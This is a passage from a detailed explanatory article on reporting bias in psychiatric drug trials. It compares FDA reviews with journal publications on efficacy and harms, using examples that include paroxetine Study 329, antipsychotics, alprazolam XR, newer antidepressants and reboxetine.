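Bias can also show up as an implausibly high number of successful trials. If 50 trials each have a 70 percent chance of reaching significance, about 35 should succeed, and 43 successes would be suspicious. In *A test for reporting bias in trial networks*, Trinquart, Ioannidis and colleagues (2014) made this comparison across all 12 antidepressants. They estimated each trial's chance of success from the average effect size for its drug. The journals contained more significant results than expected (P = 0.05, against a threshold of 0.10 set in advance), while the FDA data did not (P = 0.24).

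The result depended on what they took to be the true effect. When they used each drug's largest trial instead of its average, the signs of bias in the journals became stronger, but signs of bias also appeared in the FDA data. In simulations, a positive test result was moderate to strong evidence of bias, but a negative one was only weak evidence that a literature was sound. One likely reason is that selective publication inflates the average effect, which makes a high success rate look less suspicious than it should.

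An outsider with only the 51 published results could therefore have had good reason to suspect bias and could have estimated that the drugs' real benefit was noticeably below 0.41. They could not have worked out which trials were responsible. Trim and fill adds mirror images of published trials rather than reconstructing the missing ones, and a selection model gives a published trial extra weight without identifying the trials it stands in for. Dan and colleagues likewise do not claim to predict individual missing trials.

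Changed results are just as hard to locate. Moreno and colleagues had both sets of data, so they could draw an arrow on the funnel plot from each trial's FDA result to its journal result. A reader of the journals has only the journal results, and no analysis of those could have revealed that study 367 existed or which nine articles had left out the primary outcome.

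## What the journals left out about side effects and suicidal behaviour

All these methods are meant to recover the size of a drug's benefit. Researchers have much less often compared what the FDA's files and the journals report about harm. Turner and colleagues listed their focus on efficacy as a limitation of their 2022 update.

The main comparison on harm dates from 2016. De Vries, its lead author, summarises it in Dutch with Roest and de Jonge in *Evidence-b(i)ased psychiatrie* (2019). The comparison covered 133 placebo-controlled trials, with 31,296 patients, from FDA reviews of newer antidepressants for depression and anxiety disorders. Journals had published 102 of the trials, in 97 articles.

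### Dropouts and serious events

De Vries and colleagues first looked at how many patients stopped treatment early. In the FDA reviews, about 30 percent did, whether on a drug or placebo. About 12 percent of patients on a drug quit because of side effects, compared with 5 percent on placebo. That leaves about 18 percent on a drug and 25 percent on placebo who quit for other reasons, such as not getting better. The two differences cancel out, so a doctor who saw only the total dropout rate might think the drugs were as easy to tolerate as placebo.

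The journals reported dropouts accurately. The team divided the odds of quitting on a drug by the odds of quitting on placebo, so an odds ratio of 1.0 means no difference. In both the FDA reviews and the articles, the ratio was 1.0 for quitting for any reason and 2.4 for quitting because of side effects. One likely reason for the match is that authors have to explain why they finished with fewer patients than they started with.

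Serious adverse events are those with grave consequences, such as death or a stay in hospital. Sixty-one of the 97 articles (63 percent) did not mention them, and another 16 gave incomplete information. Some authors left out the number of events in the placebo group, so readers could not tell whether the number in the drug group was unusual. Others listed only events that they thought the drug might have caused. De Vries and colleagues objected that this judgment is subjective and does not justify omitting a worrying event.

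The team could check only 21 articles against the FDA's account. Six matched it fully. Nine gave a different number of serious events, and in the other six the descriptions were missing or different, even for events as important as suicide attempts. The discrepancies often made the drug look better against placebo. These 21 articles may also be among the better ones, because they at least reported serious events.

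Because so few numbers were usable, de Vries and colleagues compared the serious events case by case instead of pooling them. There is therefore no figure for harm comparable to the 32 percent by which the journals inflated the benefit.

### Why harms are harder to match

Trials usually have no primary outcome for harms that researchers could compare between the FDA review and the journal article. Investigators write down what patients report, in any words they choose, and company staff later sort those words into standard terms. Protocols often do not specify how to sort them, and two honest people can sort the same notes differently.

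The FDA's reviewers also summarise harms unevenly. They may describe one patient's hospital stay in detail but give only a total for another trial. A review and an article may differ because of an omission, or because they use different cut-off dates or definitions of "serious".

Serious adverse events are rare, so to study them researchers have to pool many trials, including those that companies did not publish. This problem became urgent in the early 2000s, when regulators began to look at antidepressants in children and adolescents.

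### Children and adolescents

Doctors had little published evidence on how well the newer antidepressants worked in young people. *Perspectives on the Efficacy of Antidepressants for Child and Adolescent Depression* describes an early review that found only six published studies, three of them on fluoxetine. The five SSRI studies gave a pooled effect size of 0.26, equivalent to three or four points on a scale from 17 to 113.

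In 2003 GlaxoSmithKline reported safety concerns about its drug paroxetine (sold as Paxil in the United States) to the British authorities. A government committee then warned against using the drug for depression in anyone under 18, according to *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients*.

The following year, Whittington and colleagues compared the published trials of SSRIs in young people with unpublished data that had come to light through the British regulator. The published trials suggested that the benefits outweighed the risks. According to *Negative pressure wound therapy*, a study of publication bias in another field, adding the unpublished data reversed that balance for some of the drugs. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of many such cases, describes the balance as unfavourable for every SSRI studied except fluoxetine.

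The missing trials made a modest benefit look larger in adults, but in young people they changed the answer to whether doctors should prescribe most of these drugs at all. When the benefit is this small, a slight fall in it or a slight rise in the risk can be enough to make a drug not worth prescribing. Unlike the studies of matched cohorts, Whittington and colleagues' study compared a set of published trials with a larger set that included unpublished ones. Its result therefore shows the effect of missing trials but provides little evidence of how accurately each article reported its own harms.

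Even fluoxetine, the exception, is now in dispute. In *Necessary but still unacknowledged lessons from pediatric fluoxetine trials*, Plöderl argues that fluoxetine's advantage in young people has shrunk until the drug is clinically equivalent to placebo, and blames biases in the early trials, including outcome switching and company sponsorship.

### The FDA's count

According to *Suicide in pediatrics*, the FDA already had the unpublished trials, and it began its own analysis after a later look at paroxetine's data showed more suicidal behaviour in patients taking the drug. Hammad and colleagues published the analysis in 2006. It covered 24 trials of antidepressants in about 4,400 young patients. Companies sponsored 23 of the trials, and the US government funded the other.

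About 4 percent of patients on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 percent on placebo. None of the patients died by suicide. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* cites a second analysis that used different statistical methods and found 3 percent on the drugs and 2 percent on placebo. So the drugs added one or two cases for every 100 patients treated. Most of the trials had excluded patients who were already suicidal, so the figures may not apply to those at greatest risk.

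A rough calculation shows why no single trial could have settled the matter. If the true rates are $p_1$ on the drug and $p_2$ on placebo, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients in each group. With rates of 4 and 2 percent, that is about 1,140. The 24 trials averaged about 180 patients in total. With 90 in each group, one would expect three or four cases on the drug and about two on placebo. In more than a quarter of such trials, chance alone would give the placebo group at least as many cases as the drug group. An author could honestly report that a trial had found no sign of a problem.

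In October 2004 the FDA ordered companies to put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on all antidepressants. It told doctors to watch young patients closely for suicidal behaviour, especially in the first months of treatment. The advisory committee had not been unanimous, and the American Psychiatric Association feared that the warning would do more harm than good. *Too Many Avoidable Suicides* blames the warning for a fall in prescriptions and a rise in completed suicides among the young.

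That argument continues. Dawson and Pies conclude in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (October 2026) that the drugs protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicides in younger people. That same month, the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, announced in *Antidepressants* (2026) that it was changing how patients learn about the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

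The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The FDA counted suicidal thoughts and behaviour, which are far more common than suicide, and the trials it reviewed provided almost no evidence about deaths. If half of the 4,400 patients took a drug and none died by suicide, the true rate during a trial could still have been as high as about 1 in 730. Evidence on deaths has to come from much larger groups of patients outside trials, where comparisons are less reliable because doctors choose who gets the drug.

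### Study 329

The reported harms of Study 329, a paroxetine trial, differed from one document to the next. Between 1994 and 1997, SmithKline Beecham (later part of GlaxoSmithKline) enrolled 275 adolescents with major depression at 12 psychiatric centres in North America. The patients took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or placebo for eight weeks. Keller and colleagues published the results in the Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated.

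The company had told the FDA that the trial was negative, and the agency had agreed. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the data according to the original protocol. Patients improved by 10.7 points on the Hamilton scale with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo. The difference was not significant (P = 0.20 across the three groups) and fell well short of the four points that the protocol had set as clinically meaningful. The 2001 article had switched outcomes, and its only significant results were for four that the protocol did not contain.

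Le Noury and colleagues did not dispute the company's figures for the primary outcomes, but their figures for harms were very different. They used the clinical study report (the full record of a trial that a company writes for its own files and for regulators) and the forms on which investigators had recorded each patient's progress. The table gives the number of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in each account.

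| Account of the trial | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

A reader of the article could easily have missed even the five cases on paroxetine, because the company's coding system had put most suicidal events under "emotional lability", a phrase that suggests mood swings. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the investigators' original words with MedDRA, the dictionary regulators now use, which has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They did not know which treatment each patient had received when they recoded the events.

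Grouping events hid more of the difference. Keller and colleagues put psychiatric events in a "nervous system" category with headache and dizziness, which were common on placebo too. That category had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, less than two to one. Without headache and dizziness, it had 61 and 15, about four to one. The article also listed only events that affected at least 5 percent of patients in a group, so an event that affected four patients in a group of 93 would not have appeared.

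Le Noury and colleagues checked the original forms of 93 patients, nearly all of whom had left the trial early or become suicidal. The 31 forms from the paroxetine group contained 159 adverse events, but the company's summary listed only 136 of them. The largest category of missing events was psychiatric. Events were also missing for the other two groups, so the gaps alone do not suggest that someone was protecting paroxetine.

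Keller and colleagues, and later the company, set the unfavourable harms aside because the difference from placebo was not statistically significant, although the protocol had called for plain descriptions of harms instead of significance tests. The table shows that the result of such a test depends on how a handful of patients were classified. For paroxetine against placebo, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a P value of about 0.21 with the article's numbers, 0.07 with the study report's and 0.02 with the reanalysis's.

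Le Noury and colleagues ran no statistical tests on harms, since they knew of no valid way to interpret them. Their count of 11 cases is open to argument because it includes events that happened while patients were coming off the drug, which the company had assigned to a later phase of the study. They also acknowledged that other researchers might classify three of the cases differently. Several of them had joined the team because they already doubted the 2001 article, so they posted their data for others to check. Even so, the company's own study report listed seven cases on paroxetine and one on placebo, which was enough to call for a warning in the article.

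### Study reports and patients' forms

The team had to negotiate with GlaxoSmithKline for access to the forms from Study 329. The company provided about 77,000 pages through a remote desktop so awkward that effectively only one person could do the work, and the team reviewed the forms of a third of the patients. At least 1,000 pages were missing from those forms.

Study reports are easier to obtain in large numbers and contain much that journal articles lack. Le Noury and colleagues cite a comparison of articles with trial summaries for 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs. The articles left out 94 of the 151 deaths and 8 of the 15 suicides reported in the summaries.

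NHS's *Suicidality and aggression during antidepressant treatment* describes a larger project that tried to measure the risks of antidepressants from study reports instead of articles. The project covered 70 trials of five drugs with 18,526 patients, and most of the reports came from European and British regulators. The researchers read more than 64,000 pages, but they had lists of individual patients' events for only 32 trials and none of the patients' forms.

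The odds ratio for suicidality was 1.21, with a confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.74, which is compatible with anything from a small protective effect to a substantial increase. For adults alone it was 0.81, again with a wide interval, so the estimate for children and adolescents must have been higher than the overall figure, in line with the FDA's analysis. Aggressive behaviour was nearly twice as likely on a drug (1.93, confidence interval 1.26 to 2.95). The researchers concluded that the true risk of serious harm was still uncertain, because the events were rare and the trials had recorded them poorly. Events that were never recorded would be missing even with better access to the trial data.

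### The 2001 article today

In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges. These included unlawful promotion of paroxetine for adolescents and an allegation that the company had helped prepare and distribute a misleading journal article on Study 329. The company later told Le Noury's group that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and denied that it was false or fraudulent.

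The journal has never retracted the paper. *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (Murgatroyd, 2026) lists five formal requests for retraction between 2009 and 2023. It is an advocate's complaint, written by George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who once represented families whose children had died by suicide after taking Paxil. It asks the US National Library of Medicine to reconsider whether to keep indexing the journal.

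On 8 September 2025 Murgatroyd sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, under a consumer protection law. Three weeks later the journal attached an expression of concern to the article, a notice that warns readers while an investigation is under way. Murgatroyd and Jon Jureidini, a member of the 2015 reanalysis team, credit the lawsuit for the notice, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal would not comment on the timing. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times.

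The notice mentions "concerns that have been raised about the article" without describing any of them, so a doctor who reads it will not learn that the dispute is about suicidal behaviour. Peter Doshi, an editor at The BMJ who has long criticised the study, called the notice "devoid of detail" and asked who was carrying out the review and whether the findings would be public.

A judge dismissed the lawsuit on 24 March 2026, Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports. The ruling depended on whether a journal article is a consumer good, and the judge did not decide whether the article was accurate. Murgatroyd may file again with a different legal argument. The journal's own review was still open in early April, nearly 25 years after publication.

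## The same comparison for other drugs and for newer antidepressants

Many of the trials described so far, including Study 329, date from the 1990s, and nearly all tested antidepressants. Researchers have since repeated the comparison for other kinds of drugs, and found that the average benefit was 8 to 42 percent larger in journals than in the FDA files. For four newer antidepressants, the exaggeration was about half as large as for the older ones.

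### The same drugs for anxiety

Companies often seek approval to sell antidepressants for anxiety disorders too, such as panic disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2015 Roest, Turner, de Vries and colleagues compared the FDA reviews with the journal articles for 57 anxiety trials of nine antidepressants. The FDA had judged 72 percent of the trials positive, while 96 percent of the articles reached a positive conclusion. For depression, de Vries, Roest and de Jonge reported figures of 50 and 95 percent in *Evidence-b(i)ased psychiatry*. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought the drugs succeeded about equally often in both conditions.

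*Review identifies reporting bias in anxiety disorder trials* (The Pharmaceutical Journal) reports that 40 of the 41 positive trials were published, compared with nine of the 16 others. Three of those nine appeared as positive, usually because the articles led with a secondary outcome or used a different statistical analysis (Medical Xpress, 2015). Another three had conclusions that put a positive spin on the results. Readers could easily have recognised only three of the 16 trials as unsuccessful.

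The average effect size was 0.33 in the FDA's data and 0.38 in the journals, an increase of 15 percent. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.18), but this is weak evidence that the journals were accurate. The two averages came from largely the same trials, so chance affected both in much the same way. The test, a meta-regression, treats them as if they came from separate trials and therefore exaggerates the uncertainty about the gap between them. Turner and colleagues declined to run such a test in their 2022 update for this reason.

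### Antipsychotics

Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley (2012), in *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, applied the method to eight schizophrenia drugs. The FDA had reviewed 24 placebo-controlled trials of these drugs and considered 16 of them positive. Four trials had no journal article. The other 20 appeared in journals as 21 trials, all of them positive. There was one more because the maker of risperidone published a single trial as two, reporting the Canadian sites in 1993 and the American sites in 1994.

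Even so, the average effect size was only 8 percent higher in the journals than in the FDA reviews, at 0.48 versus 0.44. For individual drugs, the difference ranged from 4 percent lower to 20 percent higher. The method may have missed some of the inflation. In 2008 the researchers had used whichever comparison an article presented first, but this time they looked for each article's result on one of two standard symptom scales. When either the article or the FDA review lacked the necessary numbers, they used the other's, so that any error would make the two sources look more alike.

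An effect size against placebo also doesn't show how a new drug compares with existing ones, and some of the most important omissions concerned that comparison. In trial 115, which had more than 400 patients, all three doses of ziprasidone beat placebo, but haloperidol, a much older drug, beat ziprasidone on four of five rating scales. The FDA refused to approve ziprasidone in June 1998 because it could disturb the heart's rhythm and had shown no advantage to offset that risk. The agency changed its mind after an advisory committee supported the drug in 2000. Comparing the two drugs had been a secondary objective in the trial's plan, but the FDA's statistician noted that this objective had changed after the trial was over. Turner and colleagues found no article on the trial.

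Iloperidone did significantly worse than an established drug in all four of its trials, and neither of the two articles on these trials mentioned this. The article on the first three trials also stressed a favourable result for one dose of iloperidone (P = 0.047), although that trial's planned analysis, which combined two doses, was not significant (P = 0.065).

The FDA also changed how it judged the iloperidone trials. At first it counted only one of those three trials as positive. After the company appealed a rejection, the agency reanalysed the data without patients who had schizoaffective disorder, an illness related to schizophrenia. The trial it had counted as positive was no longer statistically significant, while one of the others became significant. The company could not have reported the loss of significance in its article, which came out before the FDA revealed that it would focus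 on this subgroup.

The different amounts of exaggeration also made it harder to compare classes of drugs. The effect size for antipsychotics was 16 percent larger than for antidepressants in the journals, but 42 percent larger in the FDA's data.

### Every new drug approved in 2001 and 2002

Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2008), in *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, studied drugs of every kind. They started with all the new active ingredients that the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002, except those later withdrawn, and found 164 efficacy trials in 33 applications. Chan (2008), in *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, argued that this breadth makes the findings apply to drug trials in general. But because the drugs are so varied, the results have no common scale, and the study provides no average effect size.

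By 2007, companies and investigators had published 78 percent of the trials. Trials with a favourable primary outcome had 4.7 times the odds of publication (confidence interval 1.33 to 17.1). For two of the 33 drugs, Rising and colleagues found no published trial that met their definition.

They also traced the unfavourable primary outcomes of the published trials. Of 43 such outcomes in the FDA's reviews, 20 were missing from the articles, 18 appeared with the same statistical significance, and five appeared with a different one, four of them changed in the drug's favour. Of the 99 overall conclusions that the team could compare, nine had changed, all to become more favourable to the drug.

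An innocent explanation is that the authors improved a company's analysis after the FDA criticised it. Chan replied that such corrections should not favour the company's drug so consistently, and that authors should explain in the article any change of primary outcome.

Investigators' replies to Rising and colleagues suggested that nobody had submitted the unpublished trials to a journal. One investigator considered the data "very worthwhile" but said that the company and the lead researcher had never both had time to write them up. Rising and colleagues also cited a study of 1,107 manuscripts submitted to three major medical journals, in which significant results did not improve the chance of acceptance. This evidence suggests that companies and authors were more responsible than editors for the missing articles, although investigators may not be the most reliable witnesses about their own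 unpublished work.

### Fewer failures to hide

Turner and colleagues think that the record on antipsychotics was more accurate because these drugs beat placebo by a wider margin. If most of a drug's trials succeed, its maker has few failures to leave out. The chance that a trial reaches significance in the drug's favour is roughly

$$\Phi\left(g\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}} - 1.96\right)$$

where $g$ is the true effect size, $n$ is the number of patients in each group, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the number in brackets into a probability. With 75 patients per group, a drug with the antipsychotics' effect size of 0.44 succeeds in 77 percent of trials, compared with a little under half for the older antidepressants.

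The part of the inflation that comes from missing trials is approximately

$$u\,(\bar g_{\text{published}} - \bar g_{\text{unpublished}})$$

where $u$ is the unpublished trials' share of the patients and both averages come from the FDA's data. For the older antidepressants, this gives the same 0.06 as before, from 0.27 × (0.37 − 0.15). For the antipsychotics, it is about 0.11 × (0.47 − 0.23), or 0.03. The unpublished trials were about as disappointing, relative to the published ones, in both classes. They distorted the antipsychotic average less because they made up a smaller share of the evidence.

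The same pattern appears in the much weaker trial record of extended-release alprazolam (Xanax XR), a sedative tested for panic disorder. *Unpublished trials of alprazolam XR and their influence on its apparent efficacy* (Ahn-Horst and Turner, 2023) reports that the FDA judged only one of five trials positive. Two of the other four appeared in articles as successes, and two had no article of their own.

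| Drugs | FDA trials | Positive, according to the FDA | Other trials published without becoming positive | Effect size, FDA | Effect size, journals | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alprazolam XR | 5 | 20% | 0 of 4 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 42% |
| Older antidepressants, depression | 74 | 51% | 3 of 36 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 32% |
| Antidepressants, anxiety | 57 | 72% | 6 of 16 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 15% |
| Antipsychotics | 24 | 67% | 0 of 8 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 8% |

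(The six anxiety trials include the three with spun conclusions, because the 2008 comparison did not count spin.)

The two groups with the most failed trials had the most exaggeration. But a small exaggeration doesn't prove honest reporting. In the antipsychotic row, the exaggeration was small even though no journal article presented any of the eight non-positive trials as non-positive. If the drugs had been weaker and the companies had behaved the same way, the published average would probably have been much further from the truth.

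The drug's strength is only part of the explanation, though. Antidepressants had nearly the same effect size in anxiety as in depression, yet a much higher share of the anxiety trials succeeded. By the formula above, a 72 percent success rate at an effect size of 0.33 would take about 120 patients per group, so the anxiety trials may have been larger. Alprazolam had the same effect size too, but most of its trials failed, partly because the FDA required success on every primary outcome. The agency counted one trial as a failure even though alprazolam beat placebo on five of the seven primary outcomes. A company therefore has fewer failures to hide if it runs larger trials or faces a less demanding test, even if its drug is no better.

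The 42 percent figure for alprazolam is imprecise because the FDA-based effect size comes from only four trials and has a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.60. The fifth trial was also unsuccessful, but the public review contained no figures for it. When Ahn-Horst and Turner requested them, the FDA estimated that it would not process the request until autumn 2024. The trials ran between 1986 and 1995, so they are evidence of past publication practices rather than current ones.

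In one of them, alprazolam had failed on all five primary outcomes that the researchers examined. Half of the article's results section covered an analysis that excluded four of the 15 treatment centres because patients taking placebo there had improved unusually well. None of the earlier examples involved this kind of altered reporting. Excluding centres for that reason tends to make a drug look more effective, even if it does nothing.

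### Four newer antidepressants

In their 2022 update, Turner and colleagues applied the method to desvenlafaxine, vilazodone, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The 30 trials of these drugs enrolled 13,747 patients, more than the 74 older trials combined, and their median size was three times that of the older trials.

The FDA judged half of the 30 trials of the newer drugs positive, about the same share as for the older drugs. The newer drugs had a smaller average effect size in the FDA's data, 0.24, but their trials were larger, which probably made up for it. At that effect size, a trial with 75 patients per group would succeed only about 31 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for one with 150 per group.

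All 15 positive trials appeared in the journals as positive. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47 percent) were transparently published, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. After adjusting for trial results, the odds of transparent publication were 6.6 times as high for the newer drugs, with a wide confidence interval (1.6 to 26.4). The average effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA reviews, an inflation of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

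The improvement was very uneven.

| Drug | FDA approval | Negative trials | Transparently published | Effect size, FDA | Effect size, journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desvenlafaxine | February 2008 | 5 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Vilazodone | January 2011 | 5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Levomilnacipran | July 2013 | 1 | 1 | Almost the same in both | |
| Vortioxetine | September 2013 | 4 | 4 | Almost the same in both | |

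Vilazodone's publication record was as bad as that of any antidepressant from the 1990s. Both of its positive trials, with 877 patients, were published as articles, but none of its five negative trials, with 2,050 patients, were. Turner and colleagues cite a review article that called those five trials "astonishingly unfavorable" and had to rely on the FDA's files to describe them. The drug's effect size was about 75 percent larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, an inflation at least as large as for most of the 12 older antidepressants.

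Vortioxetine had nine trials, five positive and four negative. Each was published in its own article, with a conclusion that matched the FDA's. A doctor reading those articles would have learned that the drug failed to beat placebo in nearly half of its trials.

For the two drugs approved in 2013, all five negative trials were transparently published. For the other two drugs, only two of ten negative trials were, which is hard to distinguish from the old rate of 11 percent. The rise to 47 percent therefore reflects good reporting of two drugs much more than a modest improvement across all four.

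### The approved doses

Turner and colleagues repeated the calculation using only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, and found no inflation. The effect size was 0.33 in both the FDA reviews and the published literature. This seems reassuring for doctors, who mostly prescribe approved doses.

However, this result was almost inevitable. Approval of a dose depends partly on these same trials, so restricting the analysis to approved doses removes many of the failures. According to the paper's list of dose groups, the restriction removed all eight trials that were missing or misreported, including every negative trial of vilazodone. The analysis therefore could not detect the effect of leaving trials unpublished. The only negative trial that remained was of levomilnacipran, and the journals had reported it accurately.

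The inflation of 0.05 is therefore the more informative figure, although it depends on including some doses whose approval was ambiguous. It also slightly understates the problem with vilazodone, because both versions of the calculation left out one of the drug's five negative trials based on the doses it tested.

### Why reporting might have improved

Several things changed at about the same time. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish a trial only if the investigators had registered it in advance. The rule took effect in 2005, and registrations rose by 73 percent within five months. In 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which requires sponsors of many trials to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov and later post basic results there. Drug companies also faced lawsuits over hidden data, and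 researchers published several prominent studies of the problem, including the 2008 comparison. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part in improving reporting, but they also describe a wider change in attitudes and accept that reporting might have improved substantially without the rules.

The requirement to post results is the least likely cause. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, an online tracker from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, treats the law as effectively starting with trials whose results were due after January 2018. All four drugs were on the market more than four years before that, when companies did not yet face enforcement, though they may have anticipated it.

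The case for registration is somewhat better. In Turner and colleagues' list, six of the eight negative trials with a registry number were transparently published, compared with one of the seven without. A registered trial is harder to hide because outsiders know that it exists.

But five of the seven unregistered trials were of vilazodone, so the difference could equally reflect how one drug's owners behaved. Those five trials may also predate the registration rule, since both of the drug's positive trials do have registry numbers. In that case, vilazodone belongs with the older drugs in this comparison, even though the FDA did not approve it until 2011, because a drug's approval date is a poor guide to when a company decided what to do with each trial.

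A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes, because the changes all came within a few years of one another and affected every company. No group of trials faced the registration rule but not the lawsuits, or the reverse. The evidence is also weaker than the number of trials makes it look. A company usually plans the publication of a drug's trials together, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, so the 15 negative trials may represent only about four independent decisions. One company with unusually good or bad publishing habits could have changed the overall result.

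Studies of other drugs offer some support for a general improvement. Turner and colleagues cite studies of heart disease and diabetes drugs that found less publication bias among drugs approved after the 2007 law than among those approved before it. But those studies covered only "pivotal" trials, and companies and regulators often apply that label after a trial has succeeded.

Adding more recent antidepressants would give better evidence. Turner and colleagues could not do this in 2022 because the FDA had not approved any more drugs since 2013 as stand-alone treatments for major depression in general. The drugs it approved later were for narrower uses, such as depression after childbirth, or for use alongside another antidepressant.

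### Enforcement of the reporting law

Sponsors still have not posted results for 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law, according to an April press release (FDA, 2026). On 30 March, the agency sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". The 29.6 percent figure does not establish that, because nobody has compared the missing results with the posted ones. Some of the trials also had public funding. Two lawyers interviewed for *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) said that sponsors often don't know they must post results or forget the deadline, which is usually a year after the trial's main data collection ends.

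The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for a trial in violation. The FDA must first send a formal notice of noncompliance and allow 30 days for a correction. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed no fines and eight such notices since April 2021, some of them to individual doctors. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that the agency sent two more notices in October, to the companies Duchesnay and Addex.

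Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in accrued fines. That figure is better understood as the amount the FDA could have sought if it had pursued every late trial, since it has rarely taken even the first formal step. The reminders may be a sign of stricter enforcement, but Makary resigned in May, and by early December the FDA was about to get its second acting commissioner since then (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

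Companies appear to do better with studies that the FDA specifically asks for when it approves a drug. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news item from a society of regulatory professionals, describes research in which companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and made the vast majority of the results public. The FDA knows about each of these studies and expects a report on it.

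Turner and colleagues note that many journals that require advance registration still publish trials registered late or not at all. They prefer Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and provisionally accepts the article before anyone knows the results. By late 2021, more than 300 journals in various fields offered this option, but few leading medical journals did.

### Psychedelics and esketamine

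Researchers can also use the public registry to check drugs for which the FDA has not yet published a review. Cristea, Tomei and colleagues (2025), in *Selective outcome reporting and non-reporting in trials of psychedelic drugs*, used it to study trials of esketamine, psilocybin and MDMA for mental disorders. They found 98 registered randomised trials, 56 of which were listed as completed, stopped early or of unknown status by July 2024.

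Sixteen of the 56 trials had no results in a journal or on the registry, though companies did not necessarily withhold all 16. Eight were of unknown status, so some may never have finished, and five of those listed as completed had ended only in 2022 or 2023.

Cristea and colleagues could compare the registry entry with a journal article for 29 trials. Two articles had promoted a secondary outcome to primary. Seven articles, possibly including those two, gave a different time for measuring the primary outcome or reported only some of the planned times. The timing can matter a great deal if a drug's effect fades after a few days or weeks.

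These figures are not directly comparable with those from FDA reviews. A registry entry usually names the primary outcome but gives few details of the planned analysis. Cristea and colleagues could therefore detect a switched outcome, but would have struggled to detect a change in how investigators handled dropouts. The desvenlafaxine article had reached a significant result through such a change. Cristea and colleagues called for access to every dated version of the protocols and statistical plans.

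## What the FDA's own records leave out

The FDA routinely publishes reviews only of drugs it approves, and those reviews cover only trials companies ran before approval. Researchers who treat the reviews as the true record therefore leave out drugs that failed to reach the US market and carry over any mistakes or omissions in the files.

### Reboxetine

The antidepressant reboxetine has been sold in the United Kingdom, Germany and many other European countries since 1997. The FDA gave it preliminary acceptance but ultimately rejected it. In the 2000s the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses treatments for Germany's public health insurers, tried to find out how well it worked. Its staff found no reboxetine trials on the websites of the FDA or the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

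IQWiG asked the manufacturer, Pfizer, to sign an agreement to list every trial it had sponsored, supply full reports of the relevant ones and allow IQWiG to publish the data. The agreement was meant to prevent the selective disclosure that Turner feared when researchers ask companies for unpublished trials. Pfizer did not provide a complete list. Review articles showed that more trials existed. IQWiG counted at least 16 trials with about 4,600 patients, but had usable data on only about 1,600 of those patients. In its preliminary report, IQWiG concluded that it could not assess the drug. After wide publicity, Pfizer handed over most of the missing reports, and IQWiG changed its conclusion from "no statement possible" to "no benefit proven", according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

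*Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) reports the main results, from 13 trials that compared reboxetine with placebo, an SSRI or both. Data on 3,033 of the 4,098 patients (74 percent) had not been published. That total includes patients from three trials that had appeared only in articles about a subgroup of patients or a side issue such as sexual dysfunction. The table compares reboxetine with placebo and counts a halving of the Hamilton score as a response.

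| Outcome | Published trials, reboxetine vs placebo | Unpublished trials, reboxetine vs placebo | Odds ratio, published | Odds ratio, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 48% vs 27% | 42% vs 41% | 2.51 | 1.17 |
| Response | 56% vs 34% | 50% vs 47% | 2.47 | 1.24 |
| Quit because of side effects | 10% vs 10% | 12% vs 5% | 0.95 | 2.21 |

In the published data, reboxetine was clearly better than placebo and no harder to tolerate. When the unpublished data were included, its benefit over placebo was no longer statistically significant, and it had significantly more side effects than placebo. It also looked about as good as the SSRIs in the published data, but was worse than them in the full data.

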